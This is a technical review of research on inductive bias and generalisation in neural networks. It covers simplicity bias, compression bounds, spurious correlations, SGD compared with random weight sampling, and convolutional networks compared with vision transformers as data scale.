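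Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-100. Among networks wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, wider ones had lower effective dimensionality, computed from the training data alone, and lower test loss. Adding parameters did not always have this effect. In a separate experiment that varied both depth and width, wide but shallow networks had low training loss but high effective dimensionality and high test loss. Deeper networks had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss.

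They also changed the weights of a small trained network with 2,181 parameters. A large change in the 500 flattest directions changed no classifications, even at points outside the training set, while a change about a hundred times smaller in the three sharpest directions moved the decision boundary substantially. But in linear regression with independent features, moving the weights in a free direction does change predictions on new inputs. Counting free directions, as in Shah's geometric picture, can therefore exaggerate how much is left for the bias to determine in a deep network, at least close to the trained solution.

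Effective dimensionality depends on how the model is parameterised. Consider linear regression on a single example with N features, all equal to 1. The only nonzero eigenvalue is N, so with z = 1 the effective dimensionality is N/(N + 1), which rises towards 1 as features are added. If we shrink the features so that their squares always sum to 1, it stays at 0.5. For this reason, Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation, but changing the width can also change the scale of the eigenvalues. Effective dimensionality does fall as their ResNets get wider, and the fall tracks test loss, but it is weaker evidence that the wider networks compute simpler functions.

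### Language models and simple sequences

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models, on number sequences. They generated the sequences from short formulas that used addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest such formula that produces it.

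The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. The largest model, Davinci (175 billion parameters), assigned higher probability to simple sequences than much smaller models such as Ada did. Its predictions also became confident after fewer numbers.

Some of this preference exists before training. Goldblum and colleagues used GPT-2 networks with random weights to generate ten-token sequences from only two kinds of token. Repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than irregular ones. Pretrained GPT-2 networks preferred repetition even more strongly.

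The GPT-3 result is evidence that larger models favour simple outputs, not that the models themselves are simple. To recognise that 0, 3, 8, 15 follows a formula, a model needs some way of detecting the pattern, and a model that can detect more patterns may well be more complex. The larger model had also learned more from its training text, so we can't tell whether size strengthened the preference that existed before training. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't resolve this, because it compares untrained networks with trained ones and doesn't isolate the effect of size.

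### Compression bounds

Compression gives a more direct measure of a network's own complexity. It also leads to a mathematical guarantee about test error, the *countable-hypothesis bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, every function h in a countable set satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/(2n)]

R(h) is the expected error on new data and R̂(h) is the training error. Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 when error is measured as the share of images a network gets wrong. P(h) is a prior weight that one must fix before seeing the data, and n is the number of independent examples. If P(h) halves with every extra bit in a compressed description of h, then log 1/P(h) is about 0.69 times the description's length in bits. The bound holds for any prior and any training method, but it is useful only if the trained network has a high prior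 weight.

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, if we can compress the trained network to 1,000 bits, its test error is at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. At 10,000 bits, the margin is 26 points. A million parameters stored at 32 bits each give a margin of about 1,500 points. This bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules out no possible test error, because error rates cannot exceed 100 per cent.

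The bound also distinguishes learning from memorising. Random labels from ten classes contain about 3.3 bits each, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them almost certainly cannot be compressed much below 166,000 bits. The margin is then over 100 percentage points, as it should be for a network whose predictions on new images are no better than chance.

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues found that networks trained on structured data compress much further than researchers had known. According to Wilson, they proved with 95 per cent confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies at most 16.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. He also reports that, in the second descent, their larger networks compressed further than smaller ones with similar training error. This comparison is the best evidence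 for his claim about memory, because the amount of data did not change.

Generalisation error is harder to bound for language models, because their error per token has no upper limit and the tokens in a document are not independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds. It treated whole documents as the examples, but this required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely damaged their performance.

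Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, worked with individual tokens instead. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and chose points in training where each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They stored each parameter in four bits. The largest model did not survive this rounding, so they left it out. Their bound on the gap between training and test loss has four parts:

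- the cost of describing the model, C log V, where V is the number of different tokens and C is roughly the number of bits used to store the model divided by the number of training tokens, times 0.69;
- a cost for preventing the model from giving any token a probability near zero;
- a term that depends on how much the loss varies from token to token;
- the loss added by rounding the parameters.

The last two parts shrink as the models grow, so the bound gets tighter. The first two, which are the largest, stay the same because the number of parameters per token is constant. In a typical case the whole bound is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2.

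This result applies when data and parameters grow together. With 20 billion training tokens, V = 50,000 and four bits per parameter, the first part of the bound is about 1.5 nats for a one-billion-parameter model and 3 nats for a two-billion-parameter model. So at a fixed dataset size, the bound gets looser as the model grows, unless the larger model needs far fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues have some theory and evidence that larger models tolerate coarser rounding, but the effect was small with their method.

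They also estimated an upper limit on how much information a model absorbs from its data, using the same kind of calculation as Marty and colleagues. This limit grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. With a hundred times as many parameters and training tokens, it would rise only tenfold, so the limit per parameter would fall to a tenth. They found that this limit was higher for the Pythia models than the one from counting stored bits, and they expect it to become the lower of the two only at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

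### When larger models rely on shortcuts

Even if larger networks prefer simpler solutions, those solutions can be wrong. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs in which an irrelevant attribute usually predicts the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and most blonde people are women. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water.

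Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and irrelevant attribute. The researchers recorded the error in the group where the model did worst, typically blonde men or waterbirds on land. They trained with *reweighting*, which increases the weight of examples from small groups in the loss so that every group counts equally. They also built a synthetic dataset with the same structure.

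| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error, underparameterised | Worst-group error, overparameterised |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average error fell with model size on all three. The overparameterised models fitted the training examples from the small groups perfectly but did badly on new examples from the same groups.

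Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. Their synthetic dataset has 3,000 examples, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for 300 of them. The feature that really determines the label is noisy, and a model that used it alone would get about 16 per cent of the examples wrong, or roughly 480. A model large enough to fit everything therefore has less to memorise if it uses the shortcut. If all four groups were the same size, the shortcut would fail on 1,500 examples, and a model would have less to memorise if it used the real feature. In their experiments, adding parameters stopped hurting the worst group once the groups were balanced. They proved a similar result for a linear model, where each memorised example adds to the sum of squared weights, so the minimum-norm solution memorises fewer examples.

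Small models can't memorise the exceptions, so reweighting forces them to use the real feature. In the linear analysis, reweighting has no effect once a model can fit all the training data, because training converges to the same solution with or without it. The weights on the examples are not part of the data, so they count as an inductive bias, and their influence *falls* to zero as parameters are added. Shah's rule should therefore be restricted to biases that choose among functions that fit the data, because it can fail for biases that change which errors matter most.

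Discarding data worked better than reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues removed examples at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left 3.4 per cent of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and about the same average error as the best small network trained on the full dataset. With balanced data, adding parameters lowered both worst-group and average error.

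Later work helps explain why networks learn shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature in regularised linear regression, and extends the analysis to overparameterised non-linear models. Relying on the feature can lower test error when the test data contain the same correlation. Likewise, in Marty and colleagues' work on watermarks, the networks trained on the most data made the best predictions on familiar images and the least robust ones on new kinds.

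These results are compatible with Wilson's claim that larger models have stronger biases. They contradict only the further assumption that a stronger preference for simplicity makes a model better.

### Why simple functions should generalise

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a philosophical objection to that assumption. Classical learning theory explains good generalisation by the limited flexibility of the *class* of functions a model can represent. If the class can't fit arbitrary labels, training error is a reliable guide to test error, whatever the world is like. The newer explanation is that training selects simple *individual* functions from a very flexible class. This explains good generalisation only if simple functions are the right ones for the task, which the newer accounts assume without proof.

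For a class of ten functions with equal prior weights and 1,000 examples, the countable-hypothesis bound puts the test error of each function within about 5 percentage points of its training error, with 95 per cent confidence. This holds however complicated the functions are, because there are only ten of them and they were listed before anyone saw the data.

Compression bounds seem to answer the objection, because they apply to a particular trained network and are tighter for networks with shorter descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the result depends on the prior. A prior that favoured a different set of functions would give an equally valid bound. The bound is tight for short descriptions only because networks with short descriptions happen to fit real data, which is an assumption about the data.

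Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for that assumption. They compressed the labels of many real datasets far below the size random labels would need. They also arranged tabular data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks generalised well even though the images had no spatial structure, and compression bounds accounted for most of their performance. So a preference for compressible functions suits many of the datasets people use.

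Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several reasons why this might be so. The world may be simple, but they object that we can't infer this from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success. The way people collect and organise data may also create simple patterns. Or the assumption may hold only in some fields. They cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual simplicity bias is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. This finding conflicts with the more optimistic reading of Goldblum and colleagues' experiment.

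The guarantee still holds for an already compressed network, but the objection means that larger networks' preference for simpler functions can't by itself explain why they generalise better. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the same preference improved average error but made predictions much worse for the smallest groups.

### In which sense larger models are simpler

Hubinger's claim that larger models can be simpler is best supported in the setting he was discussing, where all the networks fit the same training data. In that setting, wider networks can have lower effective dimensionality and smaller compressed sizes. Neither measure depends on parameter count alone, as the wide but shallow networks show.

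The claim does not apply to language models that grow along with their datasets. Finzi and colleagues' results suggest that such models become simpler per parameter and per token, but not that a larger model contains less information in total.

It is also doubtful that networks prefer functions with short programs. If the label is known to be a parity of half the positions, specifying which half takes about 14 bits for a 16-bit string and about 19 bits for a 22-bit string. The second rule's program is therefore barely longer than the first's, yet Paren's MLPs needed about ten times as much data to learn it. Marty and colleagues' predictions succeed because they measure a feature's simplicity by how easily a network learns it, not by the length of its shortest program. This is a further problem for Hubinger's argument about mesa-optimisers, which relies on a preference for short programs.

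## Gradient descent compared with randomly sampled weights

In the experiments that Wilson cites, researchers draw all of a network's weights at random, check whether the network gets every training example right, and try again if it doesn't. They then compare the test accuracy of the networks that pass with that of networks trained by gradient descent, using the same architecture and data. Random sampling treats all weights that fit the data alike, so any advantage of the trained networks must come from optimiser bias.

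Sampled networks can still generalise, because some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others. Suppose 1,000 settings fit the training data, and 900 of them compute the same function while the other 100 each compute a different one. Random sampling returns the common function nine times out of ten. In Bayesian terms, the architecture and the sampling distribution define a prior over functions, and the networks that remain after rejecting those that don't fit the data are samples from the posterior.

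In linear regression, gradient descent from independent, normally distributed starting weights produces the same distribution of solutions as sampling weights from the starting distribution and keeping those that fit the data, so it has no advantage. When it starts from zero, gradient descent does better on average, because the weights have no random component in the directions that the data don't constrain. The size of the advantage follows Shah's rule. If deep networks behaved the same way, more data would narrow the gap between trained and sampled networks, and more parameters would widen it.

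### Early evidence for random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often SGD and random sampling produce each function in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data and identified each network's function by the labels it gave to a set of test inputs. With two classes and 100 test images, for example, this distinguishes 2¹⁰⁰ functions. They estimated the probabilities under random sampling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes random networks exactly when they are infinitely wide, rather than by sampling networks directly.

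The probabilities of reaching particular functions by SGD and by random sampling agreed closely for several architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions were simple and had low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that architecture bias is the main reason networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser and its settings makes "second order" differences.

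Their method could understate the optimiser's role, though. The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks, but they trained finite ones. In most runs, they also stopped training as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, so they would have missed any bias that acts later.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues sampled finite networks directly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the sampled networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, that the weights that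 fit the data and generalise well fill much more of weight space than the weights that fit it and generalise badly.

This result depended on how they compared the networks. Two networks can classify every training example correctly and still differ in training loss, because one is more confident. Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights, grouped the networks by loss and compared sampled and trained networks within each group. In the slides for a talk on the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without the grouping, because most sampled networks have higher losses. But reaching a lower loss is part of what an optimiser does, so comparing networks with equal losses removes some of the bias that the experiment is meant to measure.

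### Effects of width and depth

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that Chiang and colleagues' starting weights had also put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 give the network large outputs, so once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss becomes tiny and training almost stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD from these weights averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy, against 82.8 per cent for random sampling. With a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to the layer's size, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Random sampling did not benefit, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change how these networks classify an image.

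Peleg and Hein also started SGD from sampled networks that already fitted the training data, and further training improved almost all of them. At least part of the optimiser's bias therefore acts after a network has fitted its data, and Mingard and colleagues had usually stopped training by then.

Both kinds of bias are large in this example. Guessing would get about half the images right, so the architecture accounts for most of the improvement over chance, and SGD adds 13.5 points. Whether this refutes the volume hypothesis depends on the version, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that there are many. If the hypothesis is only that fairly good networks fill most of the volume, an average accuracy of 82.8 per cent supports it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which gradient descent and random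 sampling are about equally likely to reach a given test loss, and the 13.5-point gap is hard to reconcile with that.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network, using at most 32 training images. As the networks got wider, SGD's test accuracy improved but random sampling's hardly changed. The probability that a random network fitted the data did not change either. The wider networks that SGD found had larger margins, meaning the boundary between the two classes lay further from the images. As the networks got deeper, random sampling did worse, and SGD either did worse or stayed level. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks can do very well with enough data.

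The result for width matches what Shah's rule predicts for optimiser bias at a fixed dataset size. The deeper networks also had more parameters, but SGD gained no clear advantage from them. The influence of optimiser bias therefore depends on where parameters are added as well as how many are added.

### Typical networks on larger datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a method from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did as well as or better than networks trained with SGD. They call this a high-entropy advantage because in physics entropy is the logarithm of the number or volume of states.

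Random sampling's advantage over SGD shrank as networks got wider in all four tasks where Yang and colleagues varied width, and in at least one it had disappeared at a width of 1,000. They also describe the advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks in the abstract of the version published in 2026. Although the two groups disagree about whether SGD beats random sampling, both find that SGD does better relative to random sampling as width increases.

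Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the two groups disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Guess-and-check sampling is too slow for more than a few dozen examples, so Pakman and colleagues needed a way to find out what it would return without running it.

### Counting networks by accuracy

In Pakman and colleagues' networks, every weight is either +1 or −1, so they could count settings of the weights instead of measuring a volume. The base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. The number of possible settings is 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸, which has 22,866 digits. The *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy, can estimate how many of these settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. It starts with equal estimates for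 all combinations and takes a random walk through the settings:

1. Propose flipping the signs of a few weights, typically three to nine.
2. Measure the new network's accuracies. Accept the change with a probability equal to the estimate for the current combination divided by the estimate for the new one, or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the resulting combination by a factor, which is about 2.72 at first.
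4. When the walk has visited every combination about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue, until the factor is almost 1.

If one combination has 1,000 times as many settings as another, the walk visits it far more often at first, but each visit raises its estimate and makes the next visit less likely. The visits even out only when the larger combination's estimate is about 1,000 times the other's, so the ratio of the estimates gives the ratio of the numbers of settings. The smaller factors then make the estimates more precise.

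Every step requires testing a network on 10,000 images. To save time, Pakman and colleagues tracked only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a range about ten points wide, which included the most common value. They divided this range among several walks, which ran in parallel and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run still took 645 hours.

Among the weight settings with no training errors, the number of settings falls steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy, so random sampling would almost always return a network with close to that accuracy. The researchers compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by BinaryConnect, which uses only the signs of the weights for predictions but applies updates to real-valued weights. They trained with all the examples in each update (full-batch) and with small random groups (mini-batch).

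They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. The deeper network adds a small convolutional layer to the base network, and the wider one has 128 hidden units instead of 64. The table shows the trained networks' advantage in test accuracy, in percentage points, at each dataset size.

| Images | Network | Full-batch, D = 30 / 300 / 600 | Mini-batch, D = 30 / 300 / 600 |
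|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 / 16.6 / 13.5 | 27.4 / 11.7 / 6.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 / 8.3 / 12.6 | 16.7 / 6.5 / 7.1 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 / 15.4 / 11.9 | 27.1 / 14.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 / 14.4 / 9.1 | 24.6 / 7.3 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 / 11.3 / 5.4 | 17.5 / 6.1 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 / 15.5 / 11.5 | 25.6 / 14.9 / 11.7 |

From 30 to 300 images, all twelve gaps in accuracy between training and random sampling fell, most by about ten points or more. From 300 to 600, eight fell and four rose, three of those by about a point or less. For the base network on MNIST, accuracy rose from 28.5 to 66.6 to 75.0 per cent with random sampling, and from 58.7 to 83.2 to 88.5 per cent with full-batch training. With more data, the counts also fell more steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, for every network and both image datasets.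 Typical networks that fit the data therefore became more accurate and more similar in accuracy.

This is clear evidence that more data reduces the effect of optimiser bias on accuracy, at least up to 300 images. The evidence is less clear for the share of errors that training removes. On MNIST, with 30 images, full-batch training of the base network made 42 per cent fewer errors than random sampling, and with 600 images it made 54 per cent fewer. On Fashion-MNIST, the figure fell from 40 to 28 per cent. So on MNIST, the optimiser's effect on accuracy shrank as data grew, but the proportion of errors it removed did not.

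Dataset size doesn't fully explain the earlier disagreement either. Yang and colleagues' training sets had between 40 and 2,500 examples, and their MNIST set had only 250. With 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues still found gaps of 6.5 to 16.6 points, so something else must have contributed. Possible causes include that Yang and colleagues used weights that could take any value, and that they looked at networks with low training loss rather than all networks with no training errors. Chiang and colleagues found that sampled networks with lower loss generalise better even when all of them classify the training data perfectly, so selecting for low loss could by itself make random sampling look better.

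### Model size in the same experiment

The wider network has 151,862 weights, almost exactly twice as many as the base network. If more parameters strengthen optimiser bias at a fixed dataset size, the wider network should have larger gaps than the base network. With mini-batch training, its gaps were larger in five of the six comparisons, and the average increase across all six was about 3 points. With full-batch training, its gaps were larger in only three of the six, all on Fashion-MNIST, and the average change was almost zero.

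Many of these changes are also smaller than the variation between training runs. The largest increase was on Fashion-MNIST with 300 images, where the gap between random sampling and mini-batch training grew from 7.3 to 14.9 points. Random sampling did equally well with both networks, but mini-batch training of the base network averaged 69.4 per cent with a spread of 5.6 points, against 76.5 per cent for full-batch training. The increase may therefore be due more to unreliable mini-batch training of the smaller network than to a stronger bias in the larger one.

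Random sampling also did better with the wider network in five of the six settings, usually by about two points, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no change. Pakman and colleagues attribute this difference to the particular networks and datasets.

Depth had a more consistent effect than width. The deeper network's extra layer has only 324 weights, less than half a per cent of the total, but it reduced the gap in eleven of the twelve comparisons, mainly because the trained networks did worse. Such a small increase in parameters can't be the reason, so the results are clear about dataset size but not about model size.

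### Proofs about random sampling

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that random sampling generalises if there is enough data and a small network can closely match the true function. Suppose the small network has width w and depth d, and the sampled network has width W and depth L. With high probability, the sampled network's error exceeds a chosen tolerance on at most a fraction of about wdWL/D of new inputs, where D is the dataset size and constants and logarithmic factors are left out. This holds because the large network can reproduce the small one with an enormous number of weight settings, since many of its other weights can vary without affecting the output. These settings greatly outnumber the ones that fit the data by accident.

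With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and L = 3, the bound is 3,000/D. It guarantees nothing for 600 examples, but for 30,000 it limits the errors to about 10 per cent. Doubling W doubles the bound while roughly quadrupling the number of weights, but the bound is only an upper limit, so this doesn't show that wider sampled networks do worse. A trained network's error can be lower than a sampled network's by at most the sampled network's error, so under these assumptions the advantage of training must disappear as data grow at a fixed network size. This agrees with the trend that Pakman and colleagues found. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound no longer falls to zero as data are added.

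*How abundant are good interpolators?* (Chen and El Alaoui, 2026) derives the exact distribution of accuracy among linear classifiers that fit the training data when there are few examples per parameter. All but an exponentially small fraction of these classifiers have nearly the same accuracy, and gradient descent finds a more accurate one over a wide range of conditions. The typical accuracy rises with the number of examples per parameter and with the strength of the signal. Chen and El Alaoui also show that a very strong signal is required for an earlier analysis's conclusion that good classifiers are abundant among those that fit.

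*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simple setting, that the volume hypothesis fails when a network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when it is deep enough relative to its width. The first result fits Peleg and Hein's finding that width helps only SGD. The second fits the smaller gaps for Pakman and colleagues' deeper network, but not Peleg and Hein's finding that random sampling gets worse with depth. If these results carry over to practical networks, no rule based only on the number of parameters can predict how much the optimiser matters.

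### Changing the starting weights at larger scale

The direct comparisons remain tiny by current standards. A random labelling matches 32 two-class examples about once in four billion attempts, and 600 ten-class examples once in 10⁶⁰⁰. The computation needed for guess-and-check sampling also grows very quickly for networks, although they are not random labellings. Chiang and colleagues tried searches without gradients on larger datasets and found similar accuracy to SGD's, but they noted that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since a search is not random sampling. Pakman and colleagues' method handles more examples than guess-and-check sampling, but only up to 600 images and only for networks with binary weights. They warn that their study isn't meant as a direct model of large-scale training.

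One way to study optimiser bias with more data is to change the starting weights and train as usual. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, did this for a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5, averaged test accuracy over ten runs at each scale, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

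| Training procedure | Images per update | Difference between scales (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 128 | 26.5 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 128 | 4.3 |
| SGD, low learning rate | 16 | 22.8 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 16 | 1.6 |
| SGD, well-tuned settings | 128 | 0.0 |

With SGD at a low learning rate and 128 images per update, accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5 per cent of its training data. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this difference, so the cause was not that training had stopped too early. A higher learning rate reduced the difference, especially with small batches, and adding a penalty on large weights reduced it further. In deeper networks, large starting weights increasingly prevented SGD from fitting the training data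 at all.

CIFAR-10 has about 80 times as many training images as Pakman and colleagues' largest dataset, but the starting scale could still change accuracy by 26.5 points. A larger dataset therefore doesn't by itself remove optimiser bias from a network that can fit all the data. Das and colleagues did not vary dataset size, so they could not measure how quickly the effect declines as the dataset grows.

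It is also unclear how the scale of the starting weights affects the result. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each layer, so multiplying the weights by a constant hardly changes the function the network computes. However, larger weights make each update smaller relative to the weights. Larger starting weights may therefore affect the result mostly by acting like a lower learning rate, rather than by making different functions more likely before training.

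The well-tuned settings removed the dependence on the starting scale and raised accuracy to 94.2 per cent. They included a learning rate a hundred times higher, momentum (which carries part of each update over to the next), weight decay and randomly altered copies of the training images. Apart from the altered images, these settings are also inductive biases, so tuning removed the effect of one bias by strengthening others, while the network and original dataset stayed the same.

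## Architectures compared as training data grow

Direct comparisons with randomly sampled weights have used at most a few hundred images. Architecture bias is easier to study at scale because researchers can train two kinds of network and compare their test errors. These comparisons now extend to billions of images and mostly measure benefit rather than sensitivity.

### What convolution builds in

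A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with restrictions on its weights. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) illustrates this with an image two pixels high and three wide. A fully connected layer from these six pixels to two outputs has 12 adjustable weights. A convolutional layer with a two-by-two filter sets four of them to zero, because each output depends only on a two-by-two patch. The other eight share four values, because the same filter applies to both patches. The reduction in weights grows quickly with image size. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected layer with as many outputs as inputs has about 151 million weights, while a three-by-three filter with three channels in and three out has 81.

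The zeros build in *locality*, the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and the shared values build in *translation equivariance*, which means that the output shifts when the image does. A plain multilayer network has neither. If we shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, it would learn just as well, but a convolutional network would do much worse. In practice, convolution is only approximately equivariant, and *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traces most of the violations to aliasing, the distortion from sampling an image too coarsely.

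In Wilson's terms, these restrictions are a hard bias, which more data can't remove. A fully connected layer can represent any convolution, so it could learn one from enough data.

The vision transformer falls between the two. It cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. It applies the same weights to every patch, but its attention layers can combine patches at any distance. Before training, it has no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced this architecture in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) and found that it learns the layout from data. After training, the numbers that encode position were similar for patches in the same row or column.

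### The vision transformer result

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition when Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran their experiments. The researchers pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet (1.3 million images), a larger version of it (14 million) or a Google dataset (303 million), then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The transformers did worse than ResNets, the standard convolutional networks, when pretrained on the smallest dataset, but overtook them when pretrained on the larger ones. The researchers concluded that large-scale training "trumps inductive bias".

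Larger transformers also needed more data to outperform smaller ones. When trained on ImageNet alone, a transformer with 307 million parameters reached 76.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.9 per cent for one with 86 million. With 303 million training images, the larger one reached 87.1 per cent and the smaller one 84.2 per cent.

In a second experiment, the researchers kept each network's size fixed and trained it on 9, 30, 90 or 303 million images from the Google dataset. They paired transformers with ResNets that needed similar amounts of computation. In one pair, the transformer did much worse than a 50-layer ResNet when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. The ResNets' accuracy levelled off sooner than the transformers'.

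The transformer overtakes the ResNets as training data grow, so either convolution must exclude something useful or these ResNets must have been weaker for some other reason. If convolution only provided a helpful initial assumption that data gradually replaced, the transformer would catch up but not move ahead.

Adding parameters at a fixed dataset size also reduced the benefit of convolution. With all 303 million images, a hybrid that put convolutional layers before a small transformer reached 85.6 per cent, against 84.2 per cent for a similar transformer without them. In the largest pair, both models reached 87.1 per cent. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports that, among networks pretrained on heart recordings without labels, transformers overtook ResNets at very large model sizes rather than at large dataset sizes. These results show that larger networks don't necessarily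 gain more from a given architectural bias. They don't refute Shah's rule, which concerns sensitivity rather than benefit.

### Stronger convolutional networks

Vision transformers probably overtook ResNets as training data grew more because of the particular ResNets used than because of convolution. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, point out that many papers compared vision transformers with the original ResNet design, which was several years old. They pretrained a newer family of convolutional networks on about four billion images. Their best network reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet after roughly 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Vision transformers pretrained on a similar dataset had reached between 90.2 and 90.45 per cent, which Smith and colleagues estimate took 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips.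 *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already found that well-designed convolutional networks did as well as transformers of similar size after pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet.

So convolution neither held networks back at this scale nor gave them a clear advantage. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed network. On benefit, this is closer to the view Hubinger rejected than to his own, but equal accuracy does not settle the question of sensitivity.

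### Networks with no bias towards images

Plain multilayer networks are a harder test because they have no built-in assumptions about images. Bachmann and colleagues trained them with and without pretraining on about 12 million images, and compared them with a ResNet18 that had no pretraining. All networks in the table trained on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Test dataset | Plain network | Plain network, pretrained | ResNet18 |
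|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 31.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet | 31.7% | 43.3% | 69.7% |

Extra data made up for the missing bias on three of the four datasets. But the ResNet18 was not trained on those extra images, so the table doesn't show that convolution stops helping when both networks are trained on the same data.

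The altered images were also essential. A plain network pretrained on 12 million unaltered images reached only 69.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, less than one trained on altered copies of CIFAR-10 alone. Shifting and flipping images without changing their labels trains the network to ignore position and direction, which restores, through the data, some of what convolution builds in.

Plain networks were limited more by data than by size. When parameters were scarce, error fell roughly in inverse proportion to their number, but when examples were scarce, it fell only as about D^−0.35, where D is the number of examples. The best way to use ten times as much compute was to increase parameters about 2.2 times and images about 4.5 times, whereas language models do best when parameters and data each increase about 3.2 times. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to plain networks' weaker inductive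 bias. They could not train on enough images to test whether plain networks would eventually overtake convolutional ones.

### How to read scaling curves

An inductive bias can seem unimportant when architectures are compared by accuracy but important when they are compared by how much data they need. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a network that combines convolution with attention and reached 88.56 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. A vision transformer had reached 88.55 per cent, but with 23 times as many pretraining images, 2.3 times the parameters and 2.2 times the training steps.

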